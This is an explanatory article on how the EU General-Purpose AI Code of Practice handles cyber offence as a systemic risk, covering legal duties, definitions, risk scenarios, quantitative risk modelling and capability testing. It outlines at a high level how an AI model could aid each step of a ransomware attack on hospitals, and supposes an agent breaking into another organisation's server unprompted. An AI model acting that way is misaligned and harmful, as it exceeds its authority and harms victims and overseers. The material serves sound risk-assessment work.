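# Cyber offence as a systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

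## The legal duty and what counts as cyber offence

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security Chapter (hereafter "the Code") concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

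In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) identifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; harmful manipulation of people; and cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the statute underlying the Code, applies to a provider whether or not it signs the Code.

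### Which models the duty covers

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A chatbot or coding assistant is a system built around a model. The Code covers only models, but an assessment has to consider the systems that others may foreseeably build around them.

A model is "general-purpose" if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As a practical test, the European Commission uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible for narrow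 models above this threshold and versatile models below it.

Article 51 of the Act places a general-purpose model in the more demanding class, models with systemic risk, if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models.

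A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may use the notification to argue that the model, despite meeting the threshold, does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

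Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people they serve. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. IAPP remarks that the definition of systemic risk appears circular, and turns to recital 110 of the Act for guidance.

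The duties still apply to a systemic-risk model if its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are published under a free licence. According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. A criminal who turns an open model into a hacking tool will almost never come close to that threshold, so the original provider has to consider such tools in its own assessment.

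Using a model only internally does little to exempt a provider from the legal duty either. A provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service is normally considered to have placed the model on the market. The exception for some internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

### What binds, and whom

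Under *Article 55*, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
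- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

That list does not mention cyber offence. The law requires every provider of such a model to assess systemic risks, but the express instruction to assess cyber offence each time comes from the Code, which no company has to sign.

A company that signs the Code commits to Measure 2.1. Point (1) requires it to list the risks its model might pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. Point (2) adds the four specified risks, including cyber offence, regardless of the result of that analysis. A signatory therefore cannot exclude cyber offence at the outset on the ground that its model is weak at hacking or its customers are respectable businesses. Under Measure 1.2, it can reuse earlier assessments that still fit, but it must address cyber offence for each systemic-risk model.

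A provider may conclude that the risk is low. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its simplest form is the inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm, whatever its users or the model itself try to do. Developers used this argument voluntarily before the Code existed. It differs from the argument a provider can make against classification under Article 51. That argument concerns how the model compares with the most advanced models overall, and if it succeeds, none of the Article 55 duties apply.

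Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could in principle carry out every measure and still fall short of Article 55. According to the Commission, signing gives a provider a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would. European harmonised standards will carry more weight once they exist, because a provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption of conformity for the obligations the standard covers.

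Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to explain why its means are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. It need not follow Appendix 1.4 of the Code, which lists the four specified risks, but it would still have trouble leaving out cyber-attacks. *Recital 110* includes offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that international approaches have identified, and a provider that omitted them would have to explain how it had still assessed the "possible systemic risks" of its model.

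In 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed one way of turning the Code into binding law. The 2024 version of Article 56 had allowed the Commission to give a code of practice general validity throughout the Union. Under the replacement paragraph, as published on EUR-Lex, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy, but it cannot extend the code to companies that have not signed. A later paragraph of Article 56 still allows the Commission to write common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

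### Drafts, dates and signatures

Article 56 told the drafters to take international approaches into account and to cover the type and nature of systemic risks at Union level. Both instructions shaped the Code's list of risks. Recital 110 already summarised the risks that international approaches had identified, including offensive cyber capabilities, so there was a firm basis for including cyber offence before drafting began.

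The drafters published three drafts for comment, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Cyber offence was on the list of systemic risks in all three, and the dispute was over which other risks to include. In November the list also included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By March the drafters had cut the risks that every signatory had to assess to the present four, and had moved discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights to a second list for signatories to consider. Civil-society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act.

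The text of the Act partly supports the objectors. Article 3(65) expressly includes fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination in the same sentence as offensive cyber capabilities. A defender of the shorter list can reply that the same article requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Weak models also discriminate, whereas models get better at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws as they become more capable. This is a good reason to list cyber offence, but it less clearly justifies listing harmful manipulation while leaving out discrimination.

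The final text partly accommodates the objectors. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and gives non-discrimination as one of the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their own list under Measure 2.1(1). Signatories may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of their model, but they must treat cyber offence as one and also set measurable risk tiers for it.

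The Code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the obligations began to apply on 2 August. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the obligations in full, including with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

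The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Fewer companies must assess cyber offence, because this chapter requires an assessment only from signatories that have a systemic-risk model.

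xAI signed the Safety and Security Chapter alone. Its duties on cyber offence are therefore the same as OpenAI's or Google's, and it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. When it announced the decision in July 2025 it supported the safety rules and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta is not on the list at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that month that the company would not sign, because the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta remains subject to Article 55 for any systemic-risk model it places on the Union market.

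### The wording of Appendix 1.4

Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. They add that a model might enable such attacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the potential impact of offensive operations.

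The word "enabling" means that a model need only make an attack possible, not carry it out. The Code's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum list, which points to further items of the same kind. An assessment must therefore cover attacks on critical systems but cannot stop there, because a worm that cripples thousands of ordinary businesses can also count.

The barriers to entry determine who can attack. If a model walks a beginner through an intrusion that used to take years of training, more people can attack. Impact is how much an attacker can do, and it increases if a model helps an experienced team break into fifty networks in the time it once needed for one. Both are assessed by uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with the model compared with what the same attacker could do without it. Because the definition joins the two with "or", it still covers a model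 that is useless to beginners but valuable to experts.

Four examples of automation follow:

- vulnerability discovery, which is finding flaws in software;
- exploit generation, which is writing code that takes advantage of a flaw;
- operational use, which is running the attack, for instance moving from one machine to the next inside a network;
- attack scaling, which is repeating an attack across many targets.

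The first three items come almost directly from recital 110, which gives vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use as examples of offensive cyber capabilities. The drafters added attack scaling and the reference here to barriers to entry, a phrase recital 110 uses only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both additions widen the definition to cover amateurs and mass campaigns as well as elite hackers.

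The qualifiers are much less precise, and the glossary has no entry for "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly". "Large-scale" might refer to the number of victims or to the damage at a single one. "Sophisticated" is hard to apply when a model does the difficult part of the attack. It makes most sense to judge the attack by its technique rather than the attacker's skill. Otherwise, no beginner's attack would count as sophisticated, however capable the model, and the part of the definition about barriers to entry would cover nothing. "Significantly" needs a baseline, but the definition doesn't specify whether to assume that the attacker already has a search engine, the usual hacking tools or a rival company's model.

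Recital (i) of the Code addresses such doubts by stating that Signatories are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare event can still matter if it is severe enough. To take invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that costs €10 billion has an average cost of €10 million a year, the same as ten certain attacks at €1 million each. Article 3 doesn't oblige a provider to multiply in this way, but a provider that discards a scenario merely because it is unlikely has ignored the severity part of the definition.

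The definition of systemic risk helps set the baseline, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Help that a much older or weaker model gives equally well therefore counts for little. However, the baseline should not include competing frontier models. If several frontier models make the same attack possible, the risk is still specific to frontier capabilities, and each provider has to assess it.

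Recital 110 gives some sense of what "large-scale" means, since it includes disruptions of critical sectors and chain reactions with effects on "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This describes how far the harm could reach, and a smaller attack may still qualify. The European Commission's questions and answers explain systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", which does not narrow the term. Appendix 1.2 of the Code is more useful because it lists features that make a risk more systemic: it materialises fast, sets off other failures, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors do disproportionate damage. Cyber-attacks can have all of these features, and a signatory can at least check how many are present in each scenario. No source gives a number of victims or a sum in euros at which an attack becomes large-scale.

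### Three borderline cases

Routine phishing help does not count as cyber offence. If someone asks a model to write one email that pretends to come from a bank, the email may be a crime and the provider may well want the model to refuse, but the attack is neither large nor sophisticated, and weaker models write such emails too. If a model can research thousands of employees, write plausibly to each of them, answer their replies and use the stolen passwords to enter their employers' networks, a signatory should treat that as cyber offence even though each message looks routine, because it combines attack scaling with operational use.

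Ransomware attacks on hospitals fall within the systemic risk of cyber offence if the model contributes something significant. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Hospitals belong to a critical sector, and an attack that closes emergency departments has the serious consequences for public health that recital 110 describes. The severity of such an attack and the ease of repeating it at other hospitals largely answer the objections that ready-made ransomware is hardly sophisticated and that a single hospital is hardly large-scale. If a gang that already has its tools asks a model to translate the ransom note, the model has barely changed the risk. But a model clearly lowers barriers to entry if it finds the way in, adapts the software to the hospital's network and disables the backups for a person who could do none of this alone.

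An agent that attacks without being asked is harder to classify. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Suppose a company gives an agent a task, and it breaks into another organisation's server because the data it needs is there. The barriers-to-entry limb does not fit, since there is no malicious actor. Loss of control fits well, because Samwald and colleagues define it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and list misalignment with human intent among its causes.

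Even so, a signatory should keep the case under cyber offence as well. The core of the definition covers cyber-attacks regardless of who starts them, and the two limbs that follow are only a minimum. The sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3 include offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous operation and a propensity for "lawlessness", meaning conduct without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's protected interests. If the signatory filed the case only under loss of control, its cyber tests could measure what the model does for a human attacker and miss what it does unprompted. A small unauthorised intrusion may be too minor to be a systemic event in itself, but it would be evidence of how the model behaves, and the assessment should cover larger attacks of the same kind.

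### Attacks on the provider itself

The Code also covers cybersecurity in Commitment 6, which is easy to confuse with cyber offence. Cyber offence concerns harm that a model helps to cause to others, while Commitment 6 concerns protecting the model and the provider's infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Commitment 6 corresponds to the security duty in Article 55, whereas the assessment of cyber offence falls under the duties to evaluate models and to assess systemic risks. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a well-secured model can still help its users carry out cyberattacks.

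Cyber offence and model security overlap when somebody steals a capable model. A thief who holds the weights can strip out refusals and run the model outside the provider's monitoring, which is why Appendix 1.3 lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security among the sources of systemic risk. A model is exempt from Commitment 6, which covers security, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. That exemption does not extend to the assessment of cyber offence, so a systemic-risk model still needs the assessment even if it is less capable than the best open model.

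Samwald and colleagues also describe the attacker far more precisely in the security requirements than in Appendix 1.4. The provider's defences must hold at least against insiders and against outside groups not working for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. Appendix 1.4 has no comparable profile of the attacker whom a model might help, so a signatory has to supply one itself.

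## From the definition to attack scenarios, a risk model and an estimate

A signatory supplies that profile through its risk scenarios. Under Measure 2.2 it must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk it identified under Measure 2.1, and it decides how many to write and in how much detail. The scenarios describe who attacks whom, by what means and with what harm. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A set of scenarios does not meet that definition if it omits an important route to harm.

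For cyber offence, the definition in Appendix 1.4 suggests at least two scenarios, one with a beginner and one with a skilled attacker, at least one of which targets a critical system. An agent that attacks without being asked needs a separate scenario.

How a signatory writes its scenarios affects later parts of the assessment. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenarios, so a signatory that writes only about amateurs can use less skilled testers. Appendix 2.2 removes the duty to have outside evaluators test a new model if the signatory can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. Vague scenarios make that condition easier to meet, since almost any attack resembles "criminals use the model to hack a company".

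### Evidence that does not depend on the model

Measure 3.1 requires the signatory to gather "model-independent information", meaning data and research that can inform the assessment of several models. Samwald and colleagues suggest web searches, literature reviews, market analyses of what other models can do, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with lay people. None of these methods is compulsory, and the signatory decides how broadly and deeply to search, depending on the risk. For cyber offence, the search should at least indicate how often attacks happen and succeed without the model, which is the baseline for measuring uplift.

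Records of cyber incidents are incomplete. Attackers publish little about their operations, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they can only report the attacks they notice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, when they tried to estimate how AI changes the losses from cyber-attacks. They found few figures on the success rate of individual attack steps, and different sources gave widely different values for the same statistic.

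Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk that a signatory should look for in the model and its surroundings. Besides offensive cyber skill itself, these bear most directly on cyber offence:

- the capabilities to plan over a long horizon, to use tools and to work autonomously, which let a model carry an intrusion through many steps;
- the capability to persuade or deceive, which helps with phishing;
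- access to computing power and the ease of running many copies at once, which determine how many targets an attacker can handle;
- the way the provider releases the model, and how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails;
- the vulnerability of the environment under attack;
- the offence-defence balance, "including the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors".

The last item is there because a model that finds software flaws helps both sides. A software company can use it to repair a product before anyone attacks it, while a criminal can use it to attack customers who have not installed the repair. The balance differs by target. A cloud company may patch its servers within hours, but a hospital may depend on scanners it cannot update without the manufacturer. A signatory that wants credit for the help its model gives defenders should show that this help reaches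 the target in the scenario. Murray and colleagues leave new defences out of their cyber models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders adopt it quickly, those models overstate the risk.

### A ransomware attack on a regional hospital network

The following scenario is invented, but the attackers come from a ransomware model that Murray and colleagues describe in full. They are about ten people with resources of around $1 million, their own attack infrastructure, and ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group. They are at level three on the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They also closely resemble the outside group in the Code's security requirements.

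The target is a network of three hospitals that share patient records, laboratory systems and one gateway through which staff log in from home. Its IT department does the basics well but installs updates late. To get a ransom, the group plans to encrypt the hospitals' data and threaten to publish stolen records. The table sets out the attack, and its last two columns draw largely on the reasoning that Murray and colleagues collected for their ransomware model.

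| Step | What the group does | Where the model may help | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Exploits a publicly known flaw in the gateway | Adapts published attack code and corrects it when it fails | An updated gateway closes the route |
| Taking hold | Runs its own code and gains administrator rights | Writes and disguises scripts, checks for common configuration errors | Detection software, tightly restricted accounts |
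| Spreading | Moves through the network to records, laboratories and backups | Maps the network and automates the search | Separation between parts of the network |
| Stealing | Copies patient records | Sorts the files and picks out the most sensitive | Monitoring of outgoing traffic |
| Encrypting | Disables backups and locks the systems | Finds backups, automates the work | Backups kept offline |
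| Extorting | Demands payment | Researches the victim and drafts messages | The hospitals' finances and their policy on paying |

If the attack succeeds, ambulances drive to more distant hospitals, surgeons postpone operations, and staff work on paper for weeks. Some patients may die because treatment comes too late. The financial harm includes the cost of restoring systems, lost income and any ransom. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, to keep their scenarios comparable, though they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can cause deaths. For a hospital, a signatory should report deaths and delayed treatment on a separate line, because a figure in euros would either omit them or include an unstated monetary value for them.

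This group could probably carry out most of the attack without help, so the uplift may be modest at any one hospital but much larger across the region. If agents do the routine work, the same ten people might attack several hospital networks in the month they once needed for one.

A second version of the scenario would replace the ten professionals with two people who have about €10,000 and cannot get past the gateway by themselves. This version needs its own analysis because there are far more such people and the model would have to do much more for each of them. Murray and colleagues warn that such cases are hard to quantify. If these attackers never attempt the attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it cannot give the number who will try once they have the model.

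### From scenario to risk model

Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to turn its scenarios into a risk model. The signatory must draw on everything it has learned in identifying and analysing the risk, including its test results, and should produce a structured account of the pathways from the model to harm. Samwald and colleagues explain in the glossary that people often call this "threat modelling", but they chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

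Security engineers usually do threat modelling on a system they are building or defending. They ask what an attacker would want from it, how the attacker could get in and which defences would help. An AI provider does this when it protects its own weights under Commitment 6. To assess cyber offence, it has to trace harm through other people's networks, most of which it has never seen, to the patients or businesses who bear the loss. Because both tasks are called threat modelling, a provider could easily present an analysis of its own defences as an analysis of how its model could harm others.

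The Code does not prescribe a method but requires one that is at least "state of the art", which the glossary describes as at the forefront of research and beyond best practice. Recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The "state of the art" standard is hard to apply to a young field with few published methods, and a signatory has considerable room to argue that its own method qualifies. Parts of the analysis may also overlap and repeat. For example, if a test shows that the model is unexpectedly good at spreading through networks, the signatory has to go back and revise that step.

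Dividing an attack into steps can change the risk estimate. In the baseline of their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues put the chance of getting in at 60%, running code at 50%, gaining higher rights at 70%, spreading at 65% and deploying the ransomware at 80%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the chance of completing all five is their product, about 11%. If a model raises every figure by a tenth, so that 60% becomes 66%, for example, the product rises to almost 18%, an increase of about 60%. A signatory that looked at each step alone might judge the model's help negligible every time and miss the combined effect.

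### A six-step method

Five months after the Code appeared, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed a way to do this with numbers. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in managing AI risk, and they designed the method for all four risks that the Code specifies. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and attack from existing classifications, which gives 560 combinations for cyber. They keep the plausible ones that past attacks support, and look for cases where AI adds skill, volume or something new.
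2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from past frequencies, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a score. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the attack, has the research community's confidence and is still too hard for the best models to complete.
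5. Estimate the uplift. Experts imagine a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and say what value each quantity would take if attackers had full access to it. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. Combine the answers. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the loss each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

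The core of the calculation is a single multiplication:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Where an attacker has two independent ways in, the risk model has to use the chance that at least one works. In an invented example, if an attack through the gateway works 30% of the time and one with a stolen password works 20% of the time, that chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. A model that included only the gateway would give 30%. Murray and colleagues therefore see a drawback in adding detail. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but a modeller who spells out every step is likely to omit some routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate.

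To test the third step, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and recognising a planted error is easier than judging whether a success rate should be 50% or 65%.

The method's baseline also needs adjusting for use under the Code. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers who get no meaningful help from it, but the Code gives little weight to help that a much weaker model would give equally well. The method produces an estimate for each level of difficulty, so the signatory could exclude that help by subtracting the loss at a low level from the loss at the level its own model reaches.

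### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. At one end, an amateur sends phishing emails to divert a company's invoice payments, and at the other, a leading state steals secrets with malicious software that keeps changing its form. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

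Human experts estimated the uplift in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed the results in an online workshop and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert reviewed the resulting uplift figures for implausible values.

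The experts tied their estimates to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The study's "state of the art" was a model that could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, as of October 2025. The team also estimated the losses for a future model that could solve everything in both. Models have improved since October 2025, so the first set of results doesn't describe current ones.

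At the October 2025 level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative rise in amateur phishing. Losses were higher still with a model that had mastered both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI increased losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by raising the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The study found no clear sign that ransomware groups would move from small firms to large ones, though the results for infrastructure gave some hint of such a shift.

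In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. However, part of the fall is probably an artefact. The baseline ranges had a long tail of very high losses, which pulled up the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

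Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the only scenario that both had estimated. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the human experts are more accurate, the estimates for the other eight scenarios are too low, but no data exist to show which estimates are right.

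The benchmarks are also only loosely linked to crime. Neither one tests social engineering (tricking people), yet the study found its largest uplift in a phishing scenario. The simulated experts produced that estimate by judging what else a model with a given hacking score could probably do. The estimate may well be correct, since writing a convincing email is easier for these models than exploiting a server, but the benchmark scores add little support. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

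Their figures also assume that attackers get past every safeguard. This is a sensible starting point, and a signatory needs such a figure anyway, because it must compare in its Model Report the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's full capability elicited.

### Probability, severity and the rare event

Measure 3.4 requires the signatory to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The signatory must use state-of-the-art estimation methods and take into account its scenarios, its risk model, its test results and what it knows about serious incidents. It may choose the format of the estimate. Samwald and colleagues give as examples a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a pair of numerical ranges, one for the probability in percent and one for the damage in euros.

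An invented example shows how a numerical estimate works. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make two attempts a year to attack hospital networks in the Union. If 5% of the 400 attempts succeed and each success costs €4 million, the 20 successful attacks cause an expected loss of €80 million a year. Suppose a new model then attracts another 100 groups and raises the success rate to 8%. Of 600 attempts, 48 succeed, and the expected loss rises to €192 million. The loss is 2.4 times as large because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and the success rate is 1.6 times as high. It is useful to separate these two factors because restricting access to the model might deter the new groups but do little about the experienced ones.

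The calculation so far covers only ordinary attacks. Suppose the model also creates a 0.5% yearly chance that an attack spreads through software that hospitals across Europe share and causes €20 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.5% of €20 billion, or €100 million a year. This is more than the baseline and over half the €192 million expected from ordinary attacks with the model, and it brings the total to €292 million.

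In 199 years out of 200, the loss from these causes would be around €192 million, and in the remaining year it would exceed €20 billion, so no year would have the average loss of €292 million. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that the harm exceeds a certain amount. They recommend modelling such extreme events separately, since experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

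The rare event is also the part of the estimate that is hardest to check against experience. If its yearly probability is 0.5%, there is a 95% chance that it will not happen in the next ten years. If it is 0.1%, that chance is 99%. Ten years without the event would hardly help anyone tell the two probabilities apart, yet the expected loss is €100 million at 0.5% and €20 million at 0.1%.

### Numbers and false precision

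Critics of quantification can object that an expected loss of €292 million looks like a measurement but depends heavily on a guessed figure of 0.5%. The published work has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The human experts in the cyber study were a small convenience sample. One of them gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The model also leaves out some of the ways the quantities influence one another. For example, a higher success rate should attract more criminals.

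Numbers are also easy to manipulate. A provider that lowered each of the four quantities by a quarter, giving a plausible reason each time, would cut its estimate by more than two-thirds, from €192 million to about €61 million in the example.

Murray and colleagues defend numbers mainly because people can check them. If modellers predict that damage will grow tenfold and it does not, they have to re-examine their model. If they predict only that damage will grow "significantly", they can defend the prediction after almost any outcome. Numbers also make it possible to set limits. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such estimates are harder to make for AI-enabled cyberattacks than for aircraft, because aircraft makers can test parts and collect data from millions of flights, and because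 attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to detection.

Checking risk estimates is harder in cybersecurity than this argument suggests, as Murray and colleagues partly concede. Models and criminal habits change at the same time, so a rise in attacks may have little to do with any one model. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before running controlled experiments that measure how much people achieve with and without AI. This would test individual steps of a risk model, but not its estimates of the number of criminals or of rare catastrophes.

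Still, the objection is much stronger against a single figure than against numbers in general. Someone who writes "moderate" has made the same guesses about attackers, success rates and damage, but hasn't stated them. The tenfold gap between human and simulated experts was visible because both groups had to give figures. If both had answered "substantial uplift", they would have seemed to agree. Figures also make it easier to detect a deliberately skewed estimate, provided that the signatory discloses each quantity and its source.

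Broad numerical bands answer most of the objection. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025), which Murray and colleagues discuss as an alternative, sorts probability and severity into bands that each span orders of magnitude. An assessor then has to decide whether the probability of a catastrophe is nearer to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, not whether it is 0.4% or 0.5%. The ranges that the Code gives as its third example could work the same way.

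The Code still allows a signatory to describe the risk with a single word, such as "moderate". From that word alone, a reader cannot tell whether it refers to frequent small attacks or a rare disaster, which contribute €192 million and €100 million in the example and call for different precautions. The reader also cannot tell whether the word describes the total risk or the model's contribution to it, whether it assumes that the safeguards work, or how sure the assessor is. Another company may use "moderate" to mean something else. A signatory could solve much of this by defining its words in advance, but if it gives each word a probability and a level of damage, it has in effect produced a numerical estimate.

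For the hospital example, a more useful entry would take only a few lines. It might estimate 30 to 70 successful attacks a year, costing €2–8 million each, compared with about 20 a year without the model. Separately, it might give a 0.1–2% yearly chance of an event costing €10–40 billion. All figures would assume that attackers bypass the safeguards. The expected yearly loss from the rare event would then range from €10 million to €800 million. A range that wide is uncomfortable to present to a regulator, but it accurately reflects how little anyone knows about the event and shows which assumption most needs better evidence.

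## Testing a model's cyber capability to the Code's standard

Past attacks can supply the probabilities in a risk model as long as attackers work without AI. A signatory has to test a new AI model to find out how much it raises those probabilities. Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) and effects.

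Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it places the model on the market. Measure 1.2 also calls for quicker tests throughout the model's life, for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power, and these need not meet Appendix 3. A quick automated benchmark can show that a model still in training is getting better at hacking, but the signatory needs stronger evidence before it releases the finished model.

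### What makes a test rigorous

Samwald and colleagues require "high scientific and technical rigour", which they divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which the test was run. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a copy of the hospitals' gateway and the model fails. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, or the test server may have crashed. A success can also mislead if the model's training data included the solution. The glossary lists remedies such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test data out of the training data, and closely reading the logs of each step the model took.

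External validity is how well a test result predicts what happens outside the test. A signatory can support it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from reality, and how varied it is. A model that takes over a simple network of five machines may fail on a hospital group's network, which has thousands of machines, including some scanners that run ten-year-old software. More realistic tests often have lower internal validity, because in a messy environment a model can fail for more reasons unrelated to its skill.

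Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Publishing cybersecurity tests lets other researchers repeat them, but the solutions may end up in the next model's training data, and working attack code may reach criminals. Under the Code's glossary, a signatory can instead release the test data, code and environment securely to the AI Office. This avoids both problems, but independent researchers cannot check the result.

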